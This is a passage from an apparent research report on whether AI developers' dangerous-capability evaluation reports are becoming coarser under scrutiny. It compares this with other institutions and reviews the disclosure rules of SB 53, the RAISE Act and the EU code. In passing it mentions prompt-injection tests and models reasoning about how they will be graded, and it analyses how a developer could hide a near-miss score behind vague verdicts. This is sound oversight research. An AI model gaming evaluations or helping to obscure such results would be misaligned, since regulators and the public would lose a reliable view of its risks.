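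The evidence on reputation is also fragile. Other things being equal, companies without public controversies had external scores 0.026 lower than companies with the worst record, but the difference was no longer significant when the study compared each company with itself over time. A clean record is also an ambiguous measure of threat, because it may mean that a company has much to lose or that critics have left it alone.

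The study doesn't observe any company both before and after a forensic test. Its external score measures whether a company reported on a subject, not how precisely, so a company that replaced an exact emissions figure with a wide range could keep the same score.

Research on inspections by the US Environmental Protection Agency comes closer to showing cause and effect. A study by Zakota, described by the University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2025), found that scrutiny from the agency discouraged companies from voluntarily disclosing environmental information. The effect was strongest at companies with no environmental experts on the board. But inspectors can find problems at a factory without using published figures, so companies may have been worried about the legal consequences of what they said rather than about statistical checks.

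Marquis, Toffel and Zhou found in a 2016 study that companies under more scrutiny tended to be less selective in what they disclosed. This is compatible with Lyon and Maxwell's model, in which some firms go silent, because a company can become less selective either by publishing its failures or by disclosing nothing.

Political pressure now makes it harder to tell why a company says less about its climate policy. ECGI's *Staying under the radar* found that, from 2024, many more American companies described opposition to environmental and social initiatives as a business risk. A company that says less could be avoiding accusations of greenwash or of caring too much about the climate. The 1,512-company study ends in 2022, before this shift.

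### Subsidiaries missing from the list

American companies must give the SEC a public list of their significant subsidiaries and the country where each is incorporated. Journalists and campaigners use the lists to find companies with operations in tax havens. A subsidiary generally counts as significant if it has more than 10% of the group's assets or income, and smaller ones count if together they would exceed that level.

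Companies also report all their foreign subsidiaries to the tax authorities in confidence. *Strategic Subsidiary Disclosure* (Dyreng, Hoopes and colleagues, 2018) compared the public lists with these tax filings from 2005 to 2013, so the researchers could see what companies had left out, which most outsiders cannot.

In this preliminary draft, companies were more likely to omit significant subsidiaries in tax havens than elsewhere. The tendency was twice as strong for places such as Bermuda and the Cayman Islands as for havens with larger economies, such as Ireland and Singapore. Companies that received more media coverage also omitted more, but only in tax havens. If they were simply busy or careless, they should have omitted more in other countries too.

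Dyreng and colleagues were more cautious in the version they published in 2020. They found that most companies followed the rules and that omissions were uncommon overall, though still more likely for tax havens and for companies under media scrutiny. This doesn't prove that media scrutiny caused the omissions, since journalists may pay more attention to companies that have more to hide.

There is some better evidence from changes over time. The 2018 draft cites research on two large companies whose lists changed dramatically from one year to the next without any sign that they had sold the subsidiaries. Another study it cites found that companies whose lists shrank sharply paid lower tax rates. Some of these cuts may have been legal, since a company that used to list everything can remove its minor subsidiaries without breaking the rule. The draft also cites a study of the financial results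 that companies report by region or line of business. It found that companies combined more of these results into totals when a tax haven was involved, which is the simplest form of coarsening.

Companies had little reason to fear punishment for leaving subsidiaries out of their public lists. As of 2018, Dyreng and colleagues knew of no company that the SEC had fined for it. The tax authorities already had the full list, but the omissions hid subsidiaries from newspapers, which downloaded more of the public lists each year between 2004 and 2013.

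British law required companies to list every subsidiary, but about half of the hundred largest listed companies failed to do so. *Public Pressure and Corporate Tax Behavior* (Dyreng, Hoopes and Wilde, 2014) describes how ActionAid, a campaign group, was able to name these companies and press them to comply. This would have been harder in the United States, where an outsider who notices a missing subsidiary must first work out whether it was large enough that the company had to list it.

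### Who chose the format, and what silence cost

The cases differ most in how much freedom the organisation had to remove detail.

| What outsiders tested or scrutinised | Who chose the format | Penalty for saying less | Evidence that scrutiny reduced detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company earnings | Mostly regulators | Possible action for breaking reporting rules | None from the research on missing fours |
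| Russian election results | The commission | Criticism only | Strong for the obstruction, weak for electronic voting |
| Chinese industry and investment | The bureau | Criticism only | Moderate, with bad news as a rival explanation |
| Environmental performance | Mostly the companies | Perhaps a worse reputation | Some for inspections, little for forensic tests |
| Subsidiaries in tax havens | The SEC, with a size limit | No known fines by 2018 | Moderate, from a correlation with media coverage |

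The Russian commission and the Chinese bureau provide the best evidence of a response aimed at particular tests. They also had the most freedom, since both could change what they published without asking the people who used the data, and the commission wrote the rules that would have made its obstruction a violation. A listed company can't stop publishing its income just because somebody has found a pattern in the digits, and it may find it easier to stop managing its rounding than to hide that it does so.

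A fixed format didn't stop some companies from leaving out tax havens. The rule was clear enough, but they faced hardly any risk of a fine for breaking it, and newspaper coverage could damage their reputations if they complied.

These cases probably exaggerate how often scrutiny leads organisations to report less, because an organisation that responds to a test by correcting its figures leaves no missing data for anyone to write about. It may also be hard to distinguish from one that has learned to cheat more carefully. In 2021 Sergey Shpilkin found fewer suspicious whole percentages in Russia's election results than before, though still too many to be due to chance. Some officials may have stopped inventing votes, or they may have continued but avoided round numbers.

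AI developers that design their own model reports have more of the commission's freedom than listed companies do, but their customers and regulators can object. Outsiders would find it much harder to discover what such a developer had left out. The omissions in the tax haven study were discovered because another authority held a complete list, and Russian analysts in Vlasikha had their own recordings of the count. The campaign group Citizens for Tax Justice could check financial companies' lists in the same way because those companies also report to the Federal Reserve, but it had no second list for most other companies.

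## Are AI developers' reports on dangerous capabilities becoming coarser, and why?

Developers' reports have become coarser in some places and more detailed in others, and little evidence so far suggests that developers removed detail to escape scrutiny. The best evidence comes from the biology results that Anthropic published between June and November 2026. Over that period, Anthropic stopped reporting some evaluations but continued to publish exact scores and began to show individual experts' ratings. Scores on an index of AI companies' transparency fell sharply in 2025, but most of the index covers subjects other than dangerous capabilities, and its criteria changed that year.

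### Anthropic's biology results

Anthropic uses automated tests, experts' ratings, and exercises in which teams of biologists tackle a harmless problem comparable to a dangerous one with the model's help. It has also run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The table compares what Anthropic published about Claude Mythos 5 in June with what it published about Mythos 5.1 in September.

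| Evidence | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two long virology tasks | 0.77 and 0.91 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.56 | 0.58, on an updated version |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | Success for 2 of 10 pathogens | Success for 1 of 10 |
| Experts' ratings of the model's help | Summary in words | Every rating, in a chart |
| Uplift trials | Summary in words | No separate results |
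| Team exercise | Comparison of teams, estimate of time saved | Comparison of teams |

The automated results are near the top of the six levels of detail from the 200-question example. The September card includes 95% intervals for the second and third tests, but not the outcome of each question.

Anthropic added the most detail to its reporting of experts' ratings. In June, it reported that two biology experts considered Mythos 5 at least as good as a knowledgeable specialist. In September, it published the full rating scale, from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide), and a chart with one dot for each expert's rating.

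The September card describes uplift trials in less detail than the June card, which covered two. In one, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological attack with the model's help. In the other, seven chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. The September card has no separate results for either kind of trial, although Anthropic listed uplift trials among its methods and referred to them in its conclusions. Anthropic explained that it may omit such trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. It's unclear whether that exception applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic called its most capable model but judged only modestly better than Mythos 5 in biology.

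Anthropic also changed some of the tests. When it updated the virology questions, it published scores for two older models on both versions. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 on the old version to 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. The update reversed their order, so readers can see that a gap of a few hundredths is weak evidence of which model knows more virology.

A change to the DNA test is harder to interpret. In June, Anthropic defined "high concern" as evading every screening method for at least one pathogen. In September, the definition required doing so for all ten pathogens. The change may only have corrected loose wording, and it probably didn't affect the result for Mythos 5.1, which produced a fully successful design only once. But a reader who saw only "below high concern" in both reports would not know that the threshold had risen.

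The team exercise shows how reported detail can disappear and return. In June, graders estimated that the teams' plans for protecting a crop from an engineered disease, which took 16 hours with AI, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without it. Two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams that included specialists. Anthropic called this the strongest sign from any single evaluation that Mythos 5 might be approaching CB-2, the level at which a model could replace scarce weapons experts. The September card has no estimate of time saved, but it reports that seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model.

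The estimate had returned by November in Anthropic's next card, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. The teams worked on different problems from those behind the earlier estimate of 72.5 days, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the newer model was less helpful. The quoted passages also give exact figures. For example, 13 of 16 participants in one exercise said they could not have finished in time without the model, and no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

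Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on these cards, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but asked for "clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Although the component results were exact, readers couldn't work out how Anthropic reached its verdict from them.

These cards cover only about five months and one developer, and earlier reports often lacked detail. McCaslin and colleagues found in 2025 that model reports frequently omitted basic information about methods. One of their examples is Anthropic's trial of whether Claude 4 helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. They considered the trial valuable but noted that its value is limited if outsiders can't examine how it worked.

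### OpenAI's verdicts and retired tests

In 2025 OpenAI began to treat models as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that they could give meaningful help. It first did this with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, and the decision activated extra safeguards. OpenAI then made the same decision about the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers.

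This kind of verdict is coarse, because it could apply to a model slightly below the threshold or to one far above it. But it also commits the developer to safeguards, so a wish to avoid safeguards can't explain it. OpenAI also kept reporting separate tests. Its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 has sections on individual biology evaluations, including one on troubleshooting virology experiments with images and another on laboratory protocols.

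Outside biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is precise but hard to compare with earlier reports. OpenAI retired two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or website to take control of a model. Recent models scored so well on these tests that the results no longer distinguished between them. OpenAI also warned that readers should generally not compare its latest safety scores with those in previous cards, because the questions, policies and graders change.

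The card's log of corrections shows that on September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised its published results on a set of health questions because it had run the test with the wrong settings. The log also shows that two weeks earlier, OpenAI had removed a chart comparing how often models reason about the way they will be graded. OpenAI said the chart was confusing and added examples of the behaviour instead.

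Describing an industry-wide trend would require the same test-by-test comparison of reports from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but the available comparison of those companies is much broader.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of transparency, with one point for each indicator satisfied. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

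Part of the fall comes from changes to the Index. The researchers first updated the original indicators in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. They also raised the standard for several indicators, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The set of companies and the method of collecting information changed too.

| Edition | Average score | Companies | Where the information came from |
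| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 37 | 10 | The researchers' search of public documents |
| 2024 | 58 | 14 | Reports that companies submitted |
| 2025 | 41 | 13 | Submitted reports for 7 companies, the researchers' search for 6 |

The source of the information matters because a company can publish something new in the report it submits. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounted for much of that year's rise. In 2025, the researchers had to find the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic's score may therefore have suffered from the lack of a submitted report as well as from any change in what it usually publishes.

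Four companies entered the Index for the first time in 2025. Two of them, xAI and Midjourney, shared the lowest score, 14. Without them, the average would have been about 45.5, still well below 58.

Some companies that had been in the Index before also scored much lower. Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14, while Google lost 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had withdrawn specific disclosures, which new indicators can't explain. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its main model in 2024 but not in 2025.

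The Index nevertheless provides little evidence on whether dangerous capability results are becoming coarser. Only five of its 100 indicators belong to its risk category. One covers whether the developer evaluated risks before release and disclosed the evaluations at release, but as worded, it doesn't distinguish a score of 48.5% from a band of "40 to 50%". Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models. Companies tended to disclose risk evaluations, but often without enough information for outsiders to repeat them.

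*Evaluation Cards*, an audit by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), measured that last problem on a larger scale, using about 102,000 published results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the wording of the prompt or the limit on answer length. In reports of the same tests, outsiders had provided 16.6% of these settings and developers none.

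The audit covers a single point in time, so it can't show a trend, and most of the benchmarks measure general ability rather than danger. It is useful mainly as a warning against reading too much into missing detail. Developers want to advertise high scores on general benchmarks, yet they leave out the settings there too, so some of what looks like secrecy in a biology report may come from the industry's usual habit of publishing in a hurry.

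### Reasons to prefer a vaguer report

A developer with an unwelcome result does have a reason to publish less detail, because critics can use exact figures to dispute its conclusions. In the same commentary on Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. He cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling. A critic can compare 1.9 with 2, but would have much less to dispute if told only that the model was "below the threshold".

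Crossing a threshold can also burden a developer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the widely available version of Mythos 5, it added filters that block advanced biology research and pass the user to a less capable model. It did this even though it had judged that the model fell short of CB-2. After OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached its Critical level for cyberattack, it encrypted copies of the model, tightened access to them, and paused internal work that didn't comply with the new rules. Monitoring the released model for misbehaviour also takes significant computing power, according to OpenAI. A developer facing such burdens would rather not publish a score one question below the threshold and invite an argument about whether it should count as above.

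A specific claim can also turn out to be wrong. OpenAI had to correct its health results because it had published exact values, and Anthropic revised several scores for Claude Opus 4.8 after finding errors in how the model had used its tools during testing. If either company had written only that its model "performed well", it would probably not have needed a correction. Legal liability for false statements could strengthen the incentive to be vague.

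These are reasons to expect strategic coarsening, but they don't show that it happened. Both companies published the exact figures, then published the corrections.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with evasion

Saturation is the reason developers give most clearly for dropping tests. On OpenAI's indirect prompt injection test, the previous model resisted 96.23% of attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%, which cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18. On a second test, Astra reached 99.99%. At that rate, a model would fail once in 10,000 attempts, so a test with 1,000 attempts would usually record no failures, and a better model would get the same score.

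In September, Anthropic gave a similar reason for no longer running a set of automated AI research tasks. Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them, so the scores were "no longer a significant component" of its decision about the threshold. Unlike a saturated safety test, which is good news about the model, a saturated dangerous capability test means that the model can already do what the test measured. Dropping such a test may be sensible, but it also removes a worrying result from the report.

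Another reason Anthropic wants to retire the DNA screening test is that it is increasingly concerned the results are "not meaningful proxies" for whether the designs would work biologically. The automatic scoring can reject a valid approach and accept a design that would not produce a working virus, so reporting the scores to more decimal places would not make them informative.

Some details could also help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues quote an Anthropic commitment to publish key information about its evaluations "not including sensitive details". This risk is a strong reason to withhold a working method for obtaining a pathogen, but a weaker reason to withhold a model's evaluation score, although a high score might draw an attacker's attention to the model.

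Publishing a test's questions and answers can also spoil the test, because they may end up in the data used to train the next model, which could then score well from memory. For this reason, Anthropic values the fact that its partner Dyno Therapeutics has never published the sequences in two of its biology tests. A developer could still publish results by question number without revealing the questions.

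Averages of small samples can also mislead. Three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 in September. Two gave it a 3 on Anthropic's scale, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. Publishing only their average, 2.0, would suggest agreement on a rating that none of them chose. This is a reason to show all three ratings, as Anthropic did, rather than replace them with a phrase such as "moderate uplift".

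Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1's general capability at 161.98 on an index that combines 46 results, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. Since the interval is nearly 11 points wide, the ".98" is not useful for judging the model, though an outsider checking the calculation might still want it.

The last innocent reason is that some decisions aren't determined by a score. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 mostly because experts found it weak at producing new ideas, judging strategy and knowing how specific a laboratory plan needs to be. It called its automated tests necessary but insufficient for the decision. On AI research, the most important factor was how the model performed in the daily work of Anthropic's staff. Publishing a cutoff score, such as 0.90, would have misrepresented how Anthropic decides.

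Anthropic's policy has moved in the same direction. The policy it adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a given threshold and more on the overall level of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic has also written that it "may spend less time discussing" whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. Even if the safeguards work, readers learn less about how capable the model is under this policy.

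Each innocent reason justifies withholding only certain things, so it helps to compare what a developer held back with the reason it gave.

| Reason | What it justifies withholding | What the developer could usually still publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saturation | New runs of the old test | The last score and the date of retirement |
| Help to attackers | Dangerous methods and answers | Total score and number of questions |
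| Contamination | Questions and answers | Results by question number |
| Small samples | An average with decimals | Each rating or a simple count |
| Many kinds of evidence | A single triggering score | The result of each component |

Contamination doesn't justify withholding a total score. If a developer cites it as the reason, the decision is worth asking about, though the developer may have another reason that it explained badly.

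### Signs of strategic coarsening

A coarse report is poor evidence that a developer is evasive, because careful developers also have reasons to be vague. Suppose 20% of developers are evasive and the rest are careful. If 90% of evasive developers and 80% of careful ones would report a certain result only as a verdict, then seeing such a report raises the probability that the developer is evasive from 20% to just 22%. Behavior that is rare among careful developers is better evidence. If 40% of evasive developers do something that only 5% of careful ones do, seeing it raises the probability from 20% to 67%.

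Timing is one piece of evidence about why reports become coarser. If a developer publishes exact scores for years and switches to verdicts in the first report after a critical analysis, saturation and contamination are less convincing explanations, because neither depends on when critics publish. OpenAI removed its chart from the Astra card six days after publishing it, which is fast enough to arouse suspicion, but the timing alone doesn't show whether someone had used the chart against the company or had misread it. The reports on AI research that Anthropic publishes after METR's estimate will be a better test. If they contain fewer measurements of the pace of research than the September card, critics will have a reason to ask why.

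An evasive developer would also become vague mainly near a threshold. It gains little by hiding a score far below the threshold, and has less reason to hide a score above it once it has accepted the safeguards. Developers' behaviour in biology doesn't fit this pattern well. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one virology task, just below Anthropic's mark of 0.80, while two earlier models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. This is the kind of near miss that a caliper test looks for. Anthropic published the score and attributed the result to Mythos 5 writing shorter answers and skipping small steps that earned points. This is only weak evidence of candour, because Anthropic was already applying the relevant safeguards and had little to gain by hiding the score. When OpenAI thought GPT-5 was near its High threshold in biology, it ran additional tests on a version that used more computing power.

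The measurements of AI research fit the strategic explanation better. In September, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. It had redacted many of those measures as sensitive from the public version of its August risk report. If METR's estimate of 1.9 is about right, the speedup is close to a doubling, which is where the exact figures matter most. But competitors would want to know how fast Anthropic's research is moving whatever the figures were, so Anthropic might have redacted them anyway.

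The tests that Anthropic and OpenAI retired, or plan to retire, don't consistently fit an attempt to hide danger. Developers who wanted to do that would drop unfavourable results and keep favourable ones.

| Test | Latest results | Effect of dropping it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DNA screening (Anthropic, planned) | Success for 1 of 10 pathogens, where "low concern" starts at 10 | Removes a reassuring result |
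| AI research tasks (Anthropic) | Above the best human results on many tasks | Removes a worrying result |
| Two prompt injection tests (OpenAI) | Saturated, so models resist nearly all attacks | Removes a reassuring result |

A developer might drop a test while the results are still reassuring because it expects the next model's results to be more worrying. That seems unlikely for the DNA test, since Mythos 5.1 did no better on it than Mythos 5, but the last published result doesn't rule it out.

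Anthropic's handling of other details is also evidence against simple concealment. Its September chart of a task in which models design RNA sequences left out attempts that scored below the median human, which if anything makes the models look more capable. Anthropic also disclosed that a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards had scored in the range associated with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. It called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people. Critics can dispute that judgement only because Anthropic published where the score fell.

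Whether a developer grants confidential access may be the best evidence for telling the explanations apart, because a developer worried about what the withheld material reveals has reason to keep it even from the kind of independent reviewer that McCaslin and colleagues recommend. METR tested Mythos 5.1's ability to automate research, and Anthropic reported that METR's findings were consistent with its own. In biology, outside partners built tests and graded some of the work, but the September card contains no statement from an outside reviewer who had examined all the evidence behind the CB-2 verdict. Such a statement would help even without new figures. The lack of one doesn't prove evasion, since a reviewer with the right expertise and security clearance may be hard to arrange before a release.

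### Comparing scrutinised and unscrutinised domains

These signs would be more convincing if researchers looked for them systematically. For example, they could measure how much the detail in a developer's reports on one domain, such as biology, changed after critics analysed those reports, then subtract the change over the same period in a domain that critics left alone, such as cyberattacks. This would remove the effect of anything that changed the whole report, such as a new template or a staff shortage.

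Researchers could score each result on the six levels, from 0 (nothing) to 5 (a per-item file). Suppose the average for biology falls from 3.6 to 2.4 after a critical analysis, while the average for cyberattack falls from 3.5 to 3.1. The estimated effect of the analysis is the difference between the 1.2-level drop in biology and the 0.4-level drop in cyberattack, a loss of 0.8 levels. Because the steps between levels aren't equal, the researchers should also check a simpler measure, such as the share of tests with a numerical score.

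The researchers would have to count a dropped test as 0 rather than remove it from the average. Suppose a report has four tests at level 4 and one at level 2, for an average of 3.6. If the developer drops the last test and the researchers ignore it, the average rises to 4.0 even though the report discloses less. Counting it as 0 gives 3.2. When a developer replaces a saturated test with a harder one that measures the same ability, the researchers should treat the two as one series so that they don't count the replacement as an omission.

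The comparison assumes that both domains would have changed equally without the critics. That may be false, because critics tend to focus on domains where models are getting close to thresholds, and tests in those domains also saturate sooner. Comparing the report with other developers' biology reports would help. If saturation is the reason, those reports should lose detail at about the same time. If only the criticised developer's report loses detail, saturation is less likely to be the explanation.

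There are so few major developers that chance could easily produce a striking result. Three developers with two domains each make six series. If critics analyse one series, the probability that it then loses the most detail by chance is 1 in 6. With four domains each, there are twelve series. If critics analyse two, the probability that those two then show the largest losses by chance is 1 in 66, so that result would be much harder to dismiss.

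Researchers would also need to know whether the withheld results were unfavourable, which they can't tell from a report that omits them. They could estimate the results from the last published score, ask a reviewer who has seen them in confidence, or wait for an outside evaluator to run the same test.

The existing reports could serve as a baseline for comparing disclosures before and after forensic scrutiny. The published forensic tests of AI scores covered general benchmarks, so Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet had to decide what to publish after an outsider's statistical test found a problem in their biology results.

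## How much detail do laws and reporting standards demand of AI developers?

Laws in California and New York require developers to summarize test results but not to give scores, so a developer can report 97 correct answers out of 200 as "below the threshold". Under the European Union's code of practice, developers give regulators more detail than they give the public. STREAM, a proposed standard for model reports, requires the score, the number of questions and a measure of uncertainty, but following it is voluntary.

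### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Such a company must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests models against them and responds to the results. With every new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a model report. The transparency report must include "summaries" of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

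The law doesn't define "summary". In its findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law doesn't require developers to give a score, the number of questions or a margin of error. Developers also don't have to list every test. They only have to summarise assessments made under their own framework, so a test outside it can go unreported. A single paragraph could summarise a dozen tests made under the framework.

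A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These requirements probably don't apply if the developer left out the detail from the start, for example by writing "below the threshold" instead of a score, because it has redacted nothing.

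No regulator automatically receives the unredacted report. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential assessments, normally every three months, of the risks from models that companies use internally, but these are also summaries.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm notice *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendment as a move towards California's approach. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same summaries as California's law and allows the same redactions, in nearly the same words. A developer's framework must describe its methods "in detail", a phrase missing from California's law, but this requirement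 doesn't cover test results.

New York could demand more without passing another law, because the RAISE Act lets a state office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would improve safety and transparency. That office has already opened registration, and large developers must register by January 1, 2027, when the Act takes effect, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The registration information listed in the Act covers ownership and contacts, not test results. The state's attorney general has also announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

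Illinois has also enacted a law, which takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The European Union

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, applies to the most capable models. The Code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused.

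A signatory gives the European Commission's AI Office a model report, normally unredacted, at about the time it releases the model. The report must explain how the company assessed the risks and what it found. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

Five answers would help a regulator judge whether the marking was fair but would be a poor check on the score. The chance that most of five randomly chosen answers are correct is about 47% if the model got 97 of 200 questions right, and about 59% if it got 110 right.

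The public receives much less. Signatories publish a summary of the report only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary can leave out commercially sensitive information and needs to describe the results only at a high level.

| Question | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must developers publish results? | Summaries | Summaries | A summary, where necessary |
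| Must they publish scores, numbers of questions or intervals? | No | No, but the state could add this | No |
| Must they publish a list of every evaluation? | No | No | No |
| Who sees the full version? | Nobody automatically | Nobody automatically | The AI Office sees the full model report |
| What is the largest fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

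The AI Act also allows fines for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information when the Commission requests it. The Commission can penalise a vague answer as "incomplete". These fines don't cover what a developer tells the public.

### Whether vagueness is the safer course

California and New York prohibit "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, but neither state's law has a separate penalty for vague ones. The LessWrong page *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the objection that the prohibition gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, because a court might find their statements misleading.

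The wording of the laws limits this effect. Suppose a developer miscounts and publishes 97 when the true score is 103. The error matters because 103 is above the threshold, but "below the threshold" would have been false too. If the true score is 95, the error is probably not material. In both cases, publishing only "below the threshold" would give the developer little more protection than publishing the number.

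Both laws also exempt a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption would probably cover a mistake like OpenAI's wrong settings on its health questions, if the company had taken reasonable care.

Vagueness offers the most protection to a developer that wants to hide a near miss. If the true score is 97, just below the threshold, and the developer publishes 40, it has made a false statement that could well be material. Saying only that the score was "below the threshold" hides the near miss and is true. A court might still find that statement misleading, much as securities law treats some half-truths as misleading, and "far below the threshold" would be riskier. "The results did not raise serious concerns" would be difficult to prove false because it is mostly an opinion.

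A California State Assembly analysis lists the legislature's amendments, which added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exemption weakened the incentive to be vague, and the lower penalty weakened the deterrent to lying. The new maximum is less than 0.2% of any large frontier developer's annual revenue, so a company that publishes conclusions instead of numbers is more likely to be worried about its reputation or release delays than about the fine.

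A developer that publishes nothing can still be fined, because failing to publish a compliant report is itself a violation. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, by contrast, silence goes unpunished. The laws therefore give a silent developer a reason to publish a verdict, but little reason to publish the score as well.

The rules on frameworks create a similar incentive. Both states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A company can clearly break a promise to publish the score and number of questions for every biology test, but it can hardly break a promise to "summarise relevant findings". Developers can change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

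Enforcement also favours vague disclosures. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, points out that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. A whistleblower who knows that a model got 103 questions right can show that a published score of 97 is false, but would find it much harder to disprove a statement that there were "no serious concerns".

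### The case for requiring only summaries

Lawmakers had good reasons to leave room for judgement, since a single score can't capture expert opinion and tests go out of date quickly. New York's legislature passed its Act in June 2025, about eighteen months before it takes effect, so any tests it had named could have been obsolete before developers had to comply. A rigid format might also encourage developers to choose tests that are easy to score over more informative ones.

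These are strong arguments for letting developers choose their tests, but weaker ones for letting them report only a verdict when a test produced a count, because they can report the number of correct answers and the number of questions for any such test, old or new. If those two numbers would help an attacker, the laws let the developer redact them and explain why.

### The US commitments of September 2026

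On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) says the accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation.

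A company could honour commitments of this kind without publishing any test scores. The commitments could still affect what outsiders learn, because an auditor with access to a developer's records can tell whether a model that passed a test came close to failing. The effect will depend largely on whether the audits cover evaluation results and whether the auditors publish their findings.

### What STREAM requires

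STREAM has 28 criteria for reporting a chemical or biological benchmark. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting all of it. These are the criteria that matter most for precision:

| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of questions | How many the model faced | If the developer used only part of a test, the size of the whole and how it chose the part |
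| Score | The most suitable summary, such as the average | A clearly labelled figure and a reason for choosing that summary |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of times the developer ran the test |
| Meaning of the score | Whether it could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The score ranges that would show this, and whether the developer set them before testing |
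| Answer key | Who wrote it | Any quality checks, and what happened to ambiguous questions |
| Agreement between human graders | Whether it was high | A statistic that measures it |
| Other test conditions | Results of important variations, or a statement that there were none | Summary figures, or a reason for not testing variations |

Reporting a result as "below the threshold" would fail the criteria for both the score and the uncertainty, even at the minimum. A band such as "40 to 50%" would fail too, because it is neither an average nor a measure of statistical uncertainty.

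Information reported under one criterion can also help readers work out or explain information covered by another. For example, a developer might report 200 questions and a 95% interval of 42 to 55%, but not the score. If the interval comes from the usual formula and a single run, the model must have answered 97 questions correctly. With 96 correct answers, the interval would round to 41 to 55%, and with 98, to 42 to 56%. Similarly, if the developer had dropped three faulty questions, the rule on ambiguous questions would explain a score that seemed impossible.

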